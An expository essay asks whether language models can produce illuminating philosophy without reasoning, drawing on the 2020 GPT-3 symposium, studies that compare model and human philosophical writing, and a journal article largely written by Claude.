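# Can a System Produce Philosophical Insight Without Reasoning?

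## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Such models can write philosophical arguments, objections and short essays on request, and some philosophers have found some of this writing illuminating. People who know the models well disagree about whether they reason. If the models do not reason, then some philosophical insight seems to come from a source that has never reasoned. Descartes would not have expected this problem, because he claimed that no machine could arrange words into a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins with his claim.

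The question arose fairly abruptly in the summer of 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). In July, the philosophy blog Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a symposium in which Zimmermann, Askell and seven other philosophers disagreed about what kind of system it was. David Chalmers called the model's training mindless but saw hints of general intelligence in the result. Henry Shevlin thought it even seemed to construct cogent arguments, though its workings were very different from those of a human or an animal. Amanda Askell, who then worked at OpenAI, reported that it struggled to tell whether a passage entails a statement or contradicts it, which is a very basic test of reasoning. Shannon Vallor held that understanding is a lifelong labour that GPT-3 could not perform.

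Readers then prompted GPT-3 to answer the philosophers, and the blog added extracts from four of the answers. According to the blog's note, the person prompting GPT-3 usually ran a prompt a few times and picked the best result. Three of the extracts came from users of the forum Hacker News. The fourth came from Raphaël Millière, a philosopher of cognitive science, and contains the line that started this inquiry, which says that philosophers tend to suppose, wrongly, "that all intelligent behavior is a form of reasoning". According to the extract, the mistake is easy to make because reasoning is at the core of most intelligent behaviour, but other mechanisms can produce such behaviour too. In *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020), an article for the magazine Nautilus, Millière described using an online service built on GPT-3 to generate an essay about the model, probably the same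 text. It took him little effort and some cherry-picking over several trials, and colleagues told him that it could pass for the work of a first-year undergraduate.

The texts are inconsistent about how the model differs from a human brain. In one extract, the narrator is a calculating machine that predicts the probability of outcomes and has no consciousness or pain. Another extract comes from a short story that the user sidedwards preserved in full in *GPT-3 on philosophers*. Its narrator, a computer, reads a paper according to which people think by blending concepts while computers can only sort things into categories. The narrator then recognises in the paper its own thought process and that of every human being it has known. The paper appears to be invented, and the story wrongly attributes GPT-1 to Google DeepMind. In a mock interview with Chalmers posted by the user minimaxir, the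 GPT-3 character calls the brain physical but claims that the consciousness arising from it is not.

GPT-3's passages about brains and machines are not evidence of what went on inside the model. Askell had noticed that if a prompt came from "Sarah", who likes science, GPT-3 would continue as Sarah and write favourably about science, and if it came from "Bob", who thinks science is nonsense, GPT-3 would write unfavourably about it. The passages about brains and machines came about in the same way, so the sentence about reasoning has to be judged only as an idea. The idea is respectable but not very new, since Hubert Dreyfus had spent decades arguing against AI researchers that skilled behaviour need not consist in reasoning. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, called GPT-3's replies the highlights of the symposium and quoted GPT-3's sentence about reasoning, but did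 not say that he had learned anything from it.

### The argument

Suppose, all the same, that a model's reply does teach a philosopher something. An argument then suggests itself:

1. Some outputs of language models are illuminating.
2. The models did not reason in producing them.
3. So an output can be illuminating although the system that produced it did not reason.

We will call the conclusion the separation claim. One example would establish it, but that example must satisfy both premises. Let I(x) mean "x is illuminating" and R(x) mean "the producer of x reasoned in producing it". The separation claim is then ∃x(I(x) ∧ ¬R(x)), meaning that some output is illuminating and its producer did not reason in producing it. This does not follow from ∃x I(x) and ∃x ¬R(x), because the illuminating text and the text produced without reasoning might be different texts from different models. Establishing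 the claim therefore requires either showing that no language model reasons at all or examining the system that wrote a particular illuminating text.

Random typing could also, in principle, produce philosophical insight, so the claim is only interesting if a system produces it more often than chance would.

### Illumination and reasoning

An illuminating output is a text that gives a competent reader philosophical understanding they lacked, for example through a new argument, distinction or objection. The definition leaves open how the text was produced, because requiring a reasoning author would settle the question in advance. The reader must be competent so that merely being dazzled does not count. Whether a text is illuminating also depends on what the reader already knows, so the remark about intelligent behaviour might be illuminating to a student but not to anyone who has read Dreyfus.

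Correctness is different from insight. A model that correctly defines a valid argument gives a philosopher no insight, whereas Zeno's paradoxes of motion have taught people a great deal about infinity even though almost everyone rejects their conclusion. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts by a new model online, with claims to have solved many open problems in mathematics. Oliver Laas then observed in a commentary for Estonian radio, *filosoofia automatiseerimisest* ("on the automation of philosophy"), that people look for understanding as well as solutions in philosophy, as they do in science. A machine could presumably supply many solutions without giving its readers enough understanding.

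Novelty is easy to produce. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models generate text that appears nowhere in their training data, and the GPT-3 story about the computer contains a passage in which "plant" and "animal" blend into a concept that one could call "flower". Presumably nobody had written that before or had any need for it. An old argument, by contrast, can enlighten a reader who has never met it.

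A text also doesn't count as philosophical insight just because it could pass as an expert's. *Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) tested whether readers could tell a model's answers from those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This tests resemblance, and a text can closely resemble an expert's while having much less substance. The mock interview with Chalmers, for example, reads smoothly but credits him with "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", which Thomas Nagel wrote.

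The word "reasoning" has two senses that the argument has to keep separate. In the thin sense, to reason is to reach a result through intermediate steps, each of which depends on the content of earlier ones. For example, four friends splitting a restaurant bill add up the dishes to get 80, add a tenth for the tip to get 88, and divide by four to find that they each pay 22. A mistake in the first sum would carry through to the last. A till can do the same calculation, so it can reason in this sense.

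To reason in the full sense is to draw a conclusion because one takes the premises to support it, which nobody thinks a shop till does. Suppose a woman finds the pavement wet on only one side of the street. She concludes that a cleaning lorry has been past, because she takes the dry side as evidence against rain. If a neighbour pointed out that awnings shelter the dry side, she would reconsider.

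A model might therefore reason in the thin sense but not in the full one, so the separation claim has a weaker and a stronger version. On the weaker version, a text can provide insight even if its producer never took any premise to support any conclusion. On the stronger version, it can do so even if the producer also went through no intermediate steps.

### How a language model produces text

A program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next given the tokens so far: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). In Millière and Buckner's example, "be" might get the highest probability after "To be or not to". Another program picks either the most probable token or, more often, one from a random draw weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling.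 It appends the token and feeds the longer text back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can give a different essay each time, which is why the people who prompted GPT-3 had several to choose from.

The probabilities come from training. In the main phase, pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over websites, books, articles and code, often trillions of words in all. At each position, the lower the probability the network gave the actual next token, the larger the penalty. The penalty is usually −log P, where P is that probability. With natural logarithms, a network that gave "be" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 gets about 4.6. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, repeating this over millions or billions of examples. The result is a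 base model, which is good at continuing a text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions.

GPT-3 in July 2020 was a base model. Developers now add further training, called posttraining. They first train the model on sample prompts with suitable responses, so that it learns the form of a conversation. They then use people's rankings of its responses to train it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

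Each token that a model writes becomes part of its input, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. The intermediate text before a final answer is called a chain of thought. GPT-3, released in 2020, wrote one only if the prompt called for it. Developers train the leading models of 2026 to write long ones, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the answers that scored well. The industry calls these models reasoning models, a name that assumes they reason. A chain of thought is thin reasoning only if the later steps and the answer depend on the earlier steps, and nobody can tell that just by reading it. A model that writes no chain of thought might still work through steps internally while producing a single token.

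So the mechanics do not settle whether a model reasons. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that a model cannot reason because it only predicts the next word. They find two mistakes in it. The argument ignores posttraining, which optimises a model for something other than prediction. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped people for reproduction, but people can also do logic. It is also easy to make the reverse mistake and take the name "reasoning model" as evidence that a model reasons.

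### Where the argument can give way

An opponent can deny that the outputs illuminate. Vallor compared GPT-3 to a candidate who bluffs through a first interview on phrases from the chief executive's memoir, and Millière applied Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that aims to persuade without regard for truth. This objection seems largely right about the GPT-3 of 2020. An undergraduate-level essay that somebody picked from several attempts is weak evidence of illumination. But readers may still learn something from a source that is indifferent to truth, since, as Millière notes in the Nautilus article, a bullshitter may well say true things. Determining whether anyone has learned philosophy from a model's output requires evidence about readers.

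One can also argue that the models do reason. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument about reasoning models. It argues that imitating the step-by-step process by which people think a problem through is already reasoning, because the imitation can produce new information. It accepts that this reasoning is brittle and unlike human reasoning. This argument supports reasoning in the thin sense, and a defender of the separation claim could accept all of it and retreat to the milder version of the claim.

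Earlier writers were sure that language models could not reason. Bangor University's *AI called GPT-3 can write like a human* (2020), an essay by a neuroscientist, declared that GPT-3 could never deliver any kind of reasoning. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) reached the same verdict on a much stronger successor, which solved none of the paper's 21 problems. Its author attributed the errors to a failure to grasp basic notions such as logical entailment, rather than to the kind of slip a tired person makes. But in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), which used 200 tasks that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, GPT-4 answered 97% correctly, compared with 79.5% for ChatGPT and only 10.5% for a late version of GPT-3. Both 2023 papers are old by the standards of the field, but they show that the verdict depends heavily on the model and the tasks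 used to test it. Right answers alone would also not establish reasoning in the full sense.

The remaining reply is to grant both premises and say that the reasoning happened elsewhere, in at least three possible places. One is the training data. Regina Rini, in the symposium, described GPT-3 as a statistical abstraction of the contents of millions of minds, so that when it speaks, "it is only us speaking". This reply has become somewhat stronger since, because AI companies now employ philosophers to shape their models. In Hindustan Times' *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind calls philosophy lessons a powerful mechanism for improving chains of thought. Another place is the reader. The Bangor essay held that when people read GPT-3's prose, their own brains do most of the sense-making.

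The third is the person who prompts and selects, as an example from the comments under the symposium shows. A reader asked Chalmers whether one could infer consciousness from GPT-3's size and processing without undercutting his own argument that facts about structure and dynamics never yield facts about consciousness. Chalmers put the question to GPT-3 until it produced answers he could endorse, which took two or three attempts. The text he posted describes a man called Bob, whose house and cars reveal little about his state of mind. But if someone has broken into the house, one can safely say that Bob has fears and concerns. Chalmers added in brackets that the key point was that structure can be evidence for consciousness even if it does not constitute it. The generated text does not state that principle. Chalmers either found it there or supplied it himself, and he had discarded the earlier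 attempts.

This last kind of reply is a weaker objection than it seems. Someone who accepts that Chalmers' readers learned something from the Bob passage, and that GPT-3 did not reason in producing it, has accepted the separation claim as it stands. She denies a different claim, that illumination is possible without reasoning anywhere. The philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment of a machine that looks up every reply in a table of possible conversations illustrates the difference. Such a machine could give an illuminating answer without reasoning, but whoever filled in the table may have reasoned. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not lookup tables, so it is harder to say how much credit belongs to the people whose work went into them.

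The age of the model affects how well each premise holds. GPT-3, from 2020, fits the premise that the producer did not reason, because it wrote no chain of thought unprompted and had trouble with simple entailment, but it fits the premise about illumination badly. A reasoning model from 2026 presumably does the reverse, since a philosopher is more likely to learn from what it writes, but it is much harder to argue that it took no intermediate steps. An argument that takes the illumination from new models and the absence of reasoning from old ones repeats the slip with the two existential premises, because it doesn't show that any one model has both.

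## Experiments comparing philosophy by people and by language models

The direct way to test whether a model can write illuminating philosophy is to give its writing to competent readers and find out what they learned from it. Researchers have mostly run easier tests. Some have measured how closely a model imitates the prose or opinions of particular people. Others have had philosophers grade a model's answers, or have tested whether a model can tell a good objection from a bad one. A high score on any of these tests does not by itself mean that anyone has gained an insight.

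### Passing for Daniel Dennett

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes an experiment from 2022, when GPT-3 was the most powerful model OpenAI offered. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, meaning that they trained the finished model further on this smaller body of text to make its output more like his writing. Dennett supplied the material, which came to 15 books and 269 articles, or about three million tokens.

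The team put ten questions to Dennett, on topics such as free will, God and the suffering of animals, and he wrote answers of 40 to 122 words. They then gave the model each question as if an interviewer had asked it, followed by Dennett's name and a colon, and let it continue. They kept four machine answers per question without choosing them for quality, but discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence. For two of the longer answers, they needed 16 and 22 attempts to get four usable ones. They also standardised the quotation marks and dashes so that punctuation would not reveal who wrote an answer.

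Participants saw Dennett's answer alongside four machine answers and guessed which was his. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the researchers predicted that experts on Dennett would be right at least 80% of the time.

| Group | Participants | Correct guesses | Mean rating of Dennett's answers | Mean rating of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experts | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
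| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Experts and blog readers rated how much each answer sounded like Dennett on a scale from 1 to 5. The ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of him, used the same scale to rate how much each answer sounded like a real human philosopher. The ordinary participants' guesses were not significantly better than chance. The blog readers did about as well as the experts, which may be partly explained by the fact that more than half of them had advanced degrees in philosophy.

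A score of 51% is well above the 20% that random guessing among five options would give. An expert who could always rule out three of the machine answers, and then guessed between the remaining two options, would score 50%. Some of the correct guesses had little to do with philosophy, though. The experts did best, at 80% and 76%, on the questions about David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model almost always used surnames.

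On two questions, more experts chose one machine answer than chose Dennett's. One asked whether people have free will and which kinds of freedom are worth having. Dennett replied that the questioner was already illustrating the answer, since being able to ask for reasons and consider whether they persuade you is a kind of freedom you would hate to lose. Eight of the 25 experts picked his answer. Eleven picked a machine answer that called the question huge and complex and said there are different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Distinguishing types of freedom is a standard talking point of compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if physical forces determine everything we do, and Dennett was a prominent compatibilist.

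Dennett's reply contains a small argument that may be new to a reader, whereas the machine's reply could open almost any lecture on free will. The machine's reply did well because it was typical of somebody with Dennett's views. A typical remark is more likely to pass for an expert's, but it is unlikely to give new insight to anyone who knows the subject.

The other question was whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett joked that the old-fashioned way, having a baby, still works best, and only five experts recognised the answer as his. Eleven chose a machine-written answer that some existing robots may already have beliefs. Dennett's answer seemed to be in tension with his own early work, and he later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence. The machine's answer was apparently chosen more often because it fit his published views better than his own answer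 did.

The measure would also go wrong in the opposite case. If the model had produced a brilliant objection to Dennett's theory of consciousness that he had never considered, experts would have seen at once that he hadn't written it, and it would have counted as a failure. The paper treats indistinguishability as an indirect measure of quality, and concludes that by this measure the quality was often very high. Indistinguishability seems to be a poor measure of whether the model's answers were worth reading, though a fair one of whether it had learned Dennett's manner and favourite positions.

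The ordinary participants' judgements show why illumination requires a competent reader. One machine answer described consciousness as one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe, which intimidates us because it is so close to us. The experts gave it 1.20 for resemblance to Dennett. The ordinary participants gave it 3.59 for resemblance to a philosopher, higher than their average for Dennett's own answers. Another machine answer said that nobody can treat a dog badly, then said in the next sentence that one can. The experts also gave this answer 1.20, and even the ordinary participants gave it only 2.18.

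If the model had copied Dennett's sentences, any insight in them would have been his. The researchers therefore ran the answers through Turnitin, a plagiarism detection program used by universities, which found 5% overall similarity to other texts and no match with the works used for fine-tuning. They also searched those works for strings of six or more words that appeared in the model's answers and found 21, mostly book titles and stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of". The model's answers contained 124 different five-word matches in 3,240 words, and Dennett's own answers contained 18 in 745, so per thousand words the model repeated his phrases about one and a half times as often as he did. These checks make word-for-word copying unlikely, but they cannot show that the ideas were new, since a model can restate Dennett's position in different words.

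Schwitzgebel and colleagues do not think their model had philosophical opinions or understanding. They suggest that such a machine might still produce texts that give readers new ideas, and that experts might generate many outputs and select the interesting ones. This comes close to the separation claim, but they offer it as a future possibility. The model was a version of GPT-3, so it is a fairly good fit for the premise that the producer did not reason, but nobody in the experiment reported learning anything from it.

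### Imitating opinions

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, also measured imitation, but of opinions about scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things that nobody can perceive. In an earlier survey by Henne and coworkers, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated their agreement with 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a successor of GPT-3, to answer the same survey 535 times, each time as a person with one participant's background. The background was a physicist's field, type of research and years of experience, or a philosopher's position in the debate.

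The machine personas' mean scores differed from the people's by an average of 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The closest match among physicists was on the existence of electrons, with a difference of 0.3 points. The largest difference, 24.6 points, was on a statement that general relativity is a tool for making predictions and building GPS and does not reveal an underlying order of nature. The model also reproduced the finding that physicists are somewhat more realist than philosophers of science.

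The individual answers matched much less closely. Human answers often clustered at one end of the scale or spread evenly across it, while the machine answers formed a bell curve with far less variation. A program that only repeated the average opinion of physicists, with a little noise, would do well on a comparison of averages. For the philosophers' personas, the prompt also told the model which position to take, which made a match easier.

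The authors also report that the machines held more coherent views than the people did. To measure this, they reversed the scores on the anti-realist statements, so that a high number always meant realism, and took the standard deviation σ of each respondent's scores. The coherence score is then

κ = 50 − σ,

averaged over respondents, where 50 is the largest value that σ can have. A committed realist who gives 100 to every realist statement and 0 to every anti-realist one has σ = 0, and so gets the maximum of 50. But someone who answers 50 to everything also has σ = 0 and gets the same maximum. The score rewards sitting on the fence as much as conviction. The machines led by 7.7 points among physicists and 5.0 among philosophers, and some of this lead may come from the mildness of their answers.

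Despite the title, neither the people nor the model did much philosophising in the experiment. The participants were told to answer by their immediate inclination, and the model was prompted to return thirty numbers. A reader can't get a new argument or distinction from a list of numbers, so the experiment has almost no bearing on illumination. It does show that a model can approximate philosophers' opinions fairly well without writing down any reasons for them.

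### Philosophers marking answers blind

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured quality in three successive years. They recruited 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students, ranging from a 19-year-old undergraduate to a 45-year-old professor of aesthetics. A few dropped out during the study. Every year the researchers interviewed the participants and asked each for at least two questions that would best distinguish a human answer from a machine's. One question asked for a rigorous argument that we have free will. Another asked what it is like to feel pain, and whether the explanation had captured the experience.

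Eleven philosophy professors then each answered one randomly drawn question, and a model from OpenAI answered all the questions. The participants marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. They used a rubric they had designed, with marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, coherence, rigour, depth and originality.

| Year | Model | Model's mean mark | Professors' mean mark |
|---|---|---|---|
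| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on all six scales, with the largest gap in coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and the smallest in originality (3.8 to 3.6). GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, although it could work through steps in its answer. The scores are therefore some evidence that a model can produce philosophy that philosophers rate highly without first reasoning at length in writing.

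The evidence is fairly weak, though. The preprint doesn't report the spread of the marks or any test of statistical significance, and with so few raters, a lead of 0.2 for originality could easily be noise. The professors' average rose by almost half a point over the three years, although the same eleven people wrote the answers. They may have improved or had questions that suited them better, but the markers may also have become more generous to everyone. The professors were probably not at their best, since they were paid 40 yuan a year and were given questions at random, so a logician might have had to write about pain.

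In the interviews, the participants became more critical. In 2023 one professor dismissed ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most were using such models for limited tasks, such as collecting different philosophers' definitions of the sublime. In 2025, when they marked the model above the professors, they argued that it could not do philosophy even in principle. One professor of metaphysics held that philosophical problems come from living in the world, so a machine without a world has none. Their answers to a questionnaire on AI in philosophy similarly became more favourable in 2024 and less so in 2025.

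In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, a Daily Nous post about the version of the study published in 2026, Weinberg (2026) considers two explanations. The cynical one is that the philosophers changed their standard once the machine had met it. The researchers prefer a kinder one, that taking part led the philosophers to think harder about what philosophy is and to see its core in things like embodied experience, value judgements and the willingness to question one's own concepts. Weinberg suspects that both are partly true.

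The participants marked texts, whereas many of the interview questions were about the system that produced them, so much of the gap between the marks and the interview answers is not a contradiction. A participant can give an answer 4.4 for rigour and also believe that its producer understands nothing. If she adds that the answer taught her something, she has accepted the weaker version of the separation claim. The professor of metaphysics can keep everything he or she said about embodiment however good the machine's answers become.

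But some of the interview remarks were about the texts, and these are harder to reconcile with the marks. A doctoral student complained in 2024 that the model only spliced together concepts that rarely appear side by side. A master's student said in 2025 that its answers always stay within the framework of the question and never challenge it. Yet under the rubric, only answers that engage deeply with the tradition or powerfully challenge the foundations of the question could get the top mark for depth, and the model averaged 4.1 for depth to the professors' 3.7. An average of 4.1 doesn't prove that the model's answers challenged any foundations. But if the professors' answers did so more often, one would expect the marks to show it, so the results give the goalpost explanation some support.

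The suspicion that critics invent objections to avoid crediting a machine's success has less force against the complaint that machines do not think in the right way, because people made that complaint before the model did well. In 2023, when the model was still losing to the professors, one participant reported a common view that using AI for philosophy showed no reverence for slow reading and hard thinking.

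The gap probably also arose partly because the participants had formed their opinions by talking to the models but marked single answers. The master's student had attacked a model's argument for free will with a reductio ad absurdum, which derives an absurd conclusion from an opponent's premises. He said the model either went back to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory to fill space. A system can write a good page on free will and still defend it badly, and the blind marking would assess only the page.

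None of the six scales measured whether the marker had learned anything. A professor who already knows how Kant's ethics differs from utilitarianism, another of the questions, can give a flawless answer full marks without gaining any understanding from it. The closest thing in the study to a report of insight came from a professor of political philosophy, who said in 2024 that the models were most interesting when they made a mistake or an unconventional association. She valued them as a stimulus, and if a mistake leads her to a good idea, she seems to have done most of the thinking herself.

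### Telling good arguments from bad ones

A model that could recognise a good argument would be useful to philosophers even if it wrote poorly, and it could choose among its own drafts. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested how well models judge arguments in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They put the dataset online in July 2026, but the newest models they tested are from August 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

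They are interested in what they call conceptual questions, which have no accessible right answer and no agreed method, but on which people can make progress by weighing arguments. For example, nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true, but people who disagree about it can still agree that one objection hits a central claim and another misses the point. The dataset contains 951 objections, called critiques, to 442 short positions on topics such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five other people rated smaller shares. They scored each critique on how central its target was, how strongly it hit that target, how correct and clear it was, how much of it was padding, whether it stuck to a single issue, and how good it was overall.

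One position claims to derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is, which many philosophers since Hume have thought impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry her.

The conclusion follows, and both premises look like plain statements of fact. One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. A better critique is that the "ought" is in premise 2. If all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique scores between 0.95 and 1.

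Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, gave the bad critique 0.9 and praised it as devastating. Cooper and colleagues regard this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. The model nevertheless wrote a paragraph under each heading of the rubric. It first scored the critique as strong, then cited that score in support of its overall verdict. This looks like reasoning in the thin sense, with an early mistake carried through to the end, but the written steps may not have produced the verdict.

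The models were compared on pairs of critiques of the same position. Suppose Cooper gave critique i a higher overall score than critique j, so rᵢ > rⱼ. A model that also rates i higher gets a penalty of 0, one that rates j higher gets rᵢ − rⱼ, and one that rates them equally gets half of that. Rating a terrible critique above an excellent one therefore adds a much larger penalty than swapping two mediocre ones. The best model, GPT-5, had an average penalty of 0.080, compared with 0.158 for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.173 for random ratings. Newer and larger models generally did better.

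The models still agreed with Cooper less than other people did. On a second measure, which averages the differences between two raters' scores across the rubric, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139 on the critiques that both had rated, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. The human ratings are partly subjective, but after seven or eight hours of meetings about a test set of 52 critiques, only three large disagreements remained among the raters. In one case, people agreed on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct.

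The models may have had an easier task than the scores suggest. Long critiques that the authors wrote themselves were almost always strong, and machine-written ones were disproportionately weak, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the style. The machine-written critiques are also not a fair sample of what models can write, because the authors deliberately included many that their best automatic judges disagreed about and some that those judges had wrongly rated highly.

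The authors ran several models with and without extended "thinking", and it made little difference to their philosophical performance. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.1 improved its penalty from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes are small compared with the margins of error. The authors' best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, where they can check the answers, and that this training does not carry over to philosophy. If so, the written steps of a 2025 reasoning model may have contributed little to its philosophical judgement. That would support the view that such judgement does not depend on reasoning, but the model may still have taken steps internally, and later training may have changed how much thinking helps.

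According to the paper, models occasionally seem to make a correct point by accident and then continue in a way that shows they have not understood it. The paper also reports that raters found it hard to decide how much credit such a critique deserved, because a knowledgeable reader easily fills in the good objection that a vague text only hints at. This bears on the separation claim, since a sentence that its producer did not understand could still show a reader something new. But the raters had this difficulty mainly with objections that were already obvious to them, and those can't have taught them much.

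The other remark describes a small, informal test of illumination, though the authors did not intend it as one. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings in the test set with the best models' verdicts in front of her. Her ratings moved considerably closer to the group's final average, from a distance of 0.123 to 0.077, but the improvement seemed to come mostly from checking her work a second time. Although this is one expert's impression of models from 2025, it is still a case in which a competent reader apparently learned little from machine-written philosophical assessments.

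### A competition for machine-written essays

The first AI Philosophy Competition comes closer to a deliberate test. Its organisers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, invited original essays on any philosophical topic. Each entrant may submit up to three essays by 31 October 2026. AI must generate most of the text, but some human guidance is allowed, and entrants must report how they produced each essay. The judges include David Chalmers, John Hawthorne, Hilary Greaves and at least nine other philosophers. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with a further $5,000 for creative methods. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

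The competition appears to measure only the essays' quality relative to each other, since one will win even if they are all dull. It has no human essay for comparison, and the judges know that machines wrote most of what they are reading. But expert judges reading original essays at full length are in a much better position to learn something than people marking short answers to familiar questions. The judges' comments may matter more than the ranking. If Chalmers said that an essay had shown him a new objection to one of his arguments, and explained the objection, that would be much stronger evidence of illumination than a high mark.

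Looking for the best essay also suits the separation claim, which needs only one example. The uncurated answers in the Dennett experiment showed what a model typically wrote, and an average can hide a rare good answer. But selection introduces human reasoning. An entrant who has a model write 500 essays, reads them all and submits the best has done a fair amount of philosophy. The reports on method should help if entrants say how many drafts they discarded and what they told the model to change. An essay from a single short prompt would be a much clearer example than one that its entrant had steered through twenty revisions. Even then, the model would probably be a reasoning model, and the premise that it did not reason would need a separate defence.

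A good winning essay would also be little evidence of how often models write good philosophy. Strohmaier (2026) reports in *AI for Philosophy* that journals already receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality, but he expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of future philosophical research. The same models could do both if people with enough money and patience generated many papers and found a reliable way to pick out the few worth reading.

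## Published work, interviews and case reports from philosophers who use language models

In July 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published an article that Anthropic's language model Claude had mostly written. The editors knew this. The only listed author is Simon Goldstein, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, and Claude appears in the acknowledgements. According to Jason Brennan, the journal's editor-in-chief, the publisher does not allow AI systems as authors or co-authors.

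### Who did what in the Claude article

Goldstein, in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on the blog Daily Nous that August, compared himself to a heavy-handed supervisor who writes a paper with a PhD student. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), describes the article as entirely Claude's work. The blog's introduction to Goldstein's post gives him a larger part:

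| Part of the work | Goldstein | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | Supplied it | – |
| Topic | Narrowed it | – |
| Arguments | Developed some | Supplied the rest |
| Corrections | Corrected some errors | Not specified |
| Prose | Edited some | Wrote most |
| Drafts | Approved them | Wrote them |

The row on arguments matters most for the separation claim. Suppose a reader gains a new understanding of the subject from the article. If it came from the thesis, she owes it to Goldstein, and Claude only wrote it up. If it came from an argument Claude devised, a machine output has illuminated the subject, even though Goldstein chose the topic. Many cases would fall in between, because developing an argument can mean inventing it or repairing someone else's, and Goldstein, who approved the drafts, also decided which of Claude's ideas to keep.

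The article comes with a report on how he and Claude worked together. For this purpose, a log tracing each argument to the prompt or draft where it first appeared would be more useful than any general description, but philosophers have little incentive to keep one. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025), an article about tracking AI assistance, argues that the main debates about AI in philosophy have ignored the problems of scholars who use these systems openly. Those problems presumably include the kind of reception Goldstein got.

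By late September his post had drawn more than 340 comments from philosophers, whom Svensson describes as either furious or delighted. Some wanted to resign, move to the woods and write slowly with pen and paper. Many complained that the article was wordy, complicated and clumsy, though Svensson thinks these problems are not new in philosophy. She reports that the discussion quickly turned to what philosophy is for. The comments are good evidence of what philosophers think of using AI, but probably much weaker evidence of whether anyone learned something from the article's arguments. If even one specialist named an argument in the article that she had not thought of and explained what it had shown her, that would be better evidence of learning than hundreds of delighted comments.

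Goldstein, a competent reader, was in an excellent position to learn something from Claude. He read the drafts before anyone else, and some of the arguments in them were not his. He also says that his goal is to discover new, important truths, and that using AI well increases the number discovered. If Claude showed him a good argument for his thesis that he had missed, the first premise holds, whatever the journal's readers thought. But he is not a neutral judge of the value of his own collaboration, and his general claim does not identify anything in particular that he came to understand.

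The decision to publish is weaker evidence than usual. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, a post for the journal-indexing company Cabells, says that the journal published the article knowingly to start a debate about scholarship and research. Brennan and Goldstein both described it as an experiment. An editor may reasonably print a middling paper if its origin makes it interesting, so we can't infer that the journal would have accepted the article on its arguments alone. Presumably the editors thought it met some minimum standard, though, since a plainly incompetent paper would have started a much less interesting debate.

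The journal's later policy change is also weak evidence in the other direction. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that the journal banned AI-authored work in late August. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, explained that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to identify talent. An editor could accept this reason while believing that Claude's article was excellent.

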